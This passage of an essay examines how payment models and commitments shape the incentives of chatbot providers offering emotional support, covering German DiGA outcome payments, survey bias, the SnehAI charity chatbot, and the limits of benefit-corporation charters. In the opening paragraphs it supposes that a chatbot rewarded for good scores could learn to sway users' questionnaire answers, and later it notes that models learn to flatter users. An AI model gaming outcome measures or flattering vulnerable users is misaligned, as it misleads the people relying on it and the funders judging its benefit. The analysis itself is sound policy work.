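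The German makers collect the questionnaires themselves, and *Stellschrauben für erfolgreiche Governance-Strukturen bei DiGA* (Arnold, Hasse and colleagues, 2025) treats what to require of the people who do the measuring as an open question. A chatbot that asked the questions itself could easily influence the answers, for example by asking after a pleasant conversation or by first remarking that the user has sounded much happier lately. If training rewarded good scores, the model might learn to do this without anyone programming it, much as models learn to flatter.

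Voluntary answers cause problems even when nobody cheats. The manufacturers' association VDGH complains in *Ausgestaltung der DiGA-Verordnung* (2026) that they distort the data. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users improve, and half of these but only a fifth of the others fill in the questionnaire. The provider receives 320 answers, 200 of which report improvement, so its success rate looks like 62.5% when it is 40%. An independent body would get closer to the truth by contacting a random sample of users, including those who had left, and paying them to reply.

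**Selection of users.** Many people feel better after a few months without any help, so a provider paid for each recovery has an incentive to advertise to those most likely to recover anyway. Suppose half of people with a recent breakup would recover without the app but only a fifth of those with long-standing depression would, and the app helps an extra 10 in every 100 of either group. The provider would be paid for 60 recoveries per 100 users with a recent breakup and only 30 per 100 with depression, although it helped both groups equally. Paying only for the difference in recovery rates between users and similar people without the app would remove this incentive, but that requires a comparison group, preferably a randomly chosen one.

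Paying more for harder cases is a cheaper correction, as long as someone other than the provider assesses how hard each case is. Otherwise the provider would gain by making new users look worse at the start.

Following up with users after one week would mostly reward apps for comforting them. The four-week British trial was long enough to detect growing attachment to warm chatbots but too short to show the harm from that attachment, such as lost friendships. Measuring outcomes at three months and again at a year, including for people who had stopped using the app, would catch some relapses and some slow harm, although by then other events in people's lives would make the app's effect harder to see.

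Waiting a year for payment would be hard on small companies. Paying in advance and reclaiming the money later is worse for the buyer, as the German insurers found. An insurer could instead pay most of the price at once and have a third party hold the rest until the results arrive. The provider would know the money was there, and any refund to the insurer wouldn't depend on the provider staying in business.

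Brecher, Kraft and Schmidt (2026) reviewed five years of the German scheme in *Built to Run but Stuck in First Gear* and still see a need for payment by value. That seems reasonable for a defined illness with an accepted questionnaire, but for ordinary loneliness, a provider paid by results would be trying to improve a score that its own chatbot could influence.

### Public and non-profit provision

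A provider funded by a grant receives the same income when users leave. The Population Foundation of India, a charity, built the chatbot SnehAI to answer questions about contraception, menstruation and relationships in a mix of Hindi and English. Ruchica S cites a case study that found users and the chatbot exchanged 8.2 million messages in five months, and almost half of the incoming messages contained deeply personal questions. SnehAI was made for health education, not companionship, but users treated it as a trusted friend and mentor.

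The charity had no subscription revenue to protect, but charities have to persuade funders. A figure like 8.2 million messages helps them do that, though it measures demand rather than benefit. A public service can also fail through neglect, since nobody loses money when a tired user gives up. If the government ran the chatbot, some people would hesitate to tell it about their drinking or their marriage.

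### When support is a sideline

Muldoon and Parke leave general assistants out of their argument, and a simple calculation supports that decision. Suppose an assistant has 100 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and 3% of them subscribe mainly for emotional support. If the assistant became more willing to disagree with these users and to refer them to friends or doctors, and one in ten of them cancelled, the company would lose $6 million of its $2 billion monthly revenue, or 0.3%. A companion app that lost one in ten of its subscribers would lose 10% of its revenue.

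A large company has more to lose from a scandal, and because most of its customers pay for help with work, being honest with lonely people puts less of its revenue at risk.

But a provider of an assistant doesn't make these decisions separately for each group of users. It trains a single model on everyone's reactions, so if people asking for feedback on a business plan prefer praise, the model learns to flatter lonely users too. A company that competes on its total number of users has a reason to keep free users returning, even if each one brings in little revenue. People who come for support may also be unusually loyal. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, users' attachment to it became a reason to subscribe.

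Companies that earn only a small share of their revenue from emotional support can also give it little attention. The OpenAI team that read the most disturbing conversations was tiny, and Grok did as badly as the companion apps in the simulated suicide conversations. On balance, a company that treats support as a sideline probably has less reason to prolong it, but not much reason to do it well. General assistants should therefore be less prone than companion apps to overtreatment, and at least as prone to undertreatment.

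### Promises and what makes them credible

Providers can also promise to act against their own short-term interest. Users can learn something from such a promise only if making or breaking it would be costly for a company that didn't mean it.

Session limits are easy to check, because any user can see whether the app stops. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, but a reminder that users can dismiss costs the company almost nothing. A real limit costs more, especially if a rival offers unlimited conversation. Under a flat subscription, though, a limit also saves computing power, so having one doesn't prove that the company cares about users. Whether users can pay to lift the limit is a useful sign. If they can, the company is charging for the extra hours and doesn't object to them. Limits that users choose for themselves and can't cancel until the next day would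 be better evidence of good intentions.

Refusing a source of income is more convincing than showing users a reminder. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude would carry no adverts. This means giving up revenue every month, and anyone can see whether the company keeps its word. But Anthropic left itself room to reconsider, and a company can still profit from long subscriptions to an advert-free product.

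A *duty of loyalty* would require a provider to put its users' interests ahead of its own, as a lawyer must for a client. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed such a duty for companies that hold people's personal data. A provider could adopt one voluntarily by writing it into its contract with users, which would let them sue if it broke the duty. If it only announced the duty in a blog post, American regulators could still treat a clear breach as deception. But it can be hard to tell what counts as a breach. Selling users' conversations to a dating app plainly would. Making a chatbot warmer would probably be a breach too if internal tests had shown that the change made people lonelier, but users would never see those tests. The duty would protect users much better if the provider also had to keep the tests and show them to an auditor.

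Public-benefit charters give users only weak protection. A charter protects a public benefit corporation's directors if they turn down money for users' sake, but it doesn't require them to. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a sizeable stake, not users, can sue to enforce the public-benefit purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and so is Flourish, the app that never pressed users to stay when they said goodbye in the farewell audit. The legal form therefore can't explain much of the difference between products.

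A company can also abandon its charter. xAI, the maker of Grok, began as a benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported. A charter is harder to abandon if an outside body can appoint directors or block a change of purpose, though the body's members need the time, information and independence to use that power. OpenAI's non-profit foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can both appoint directors.

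A company can also break any of these promises if it goes bankrupt. Character.AI's privacy policy didn't stop it from offering adults' chats for sale in bankruptcy. A provider could reduce that risk by deleting old conversations after a few months, which would leave less to sell. One drawback is that users' companions would remember less about their lives.
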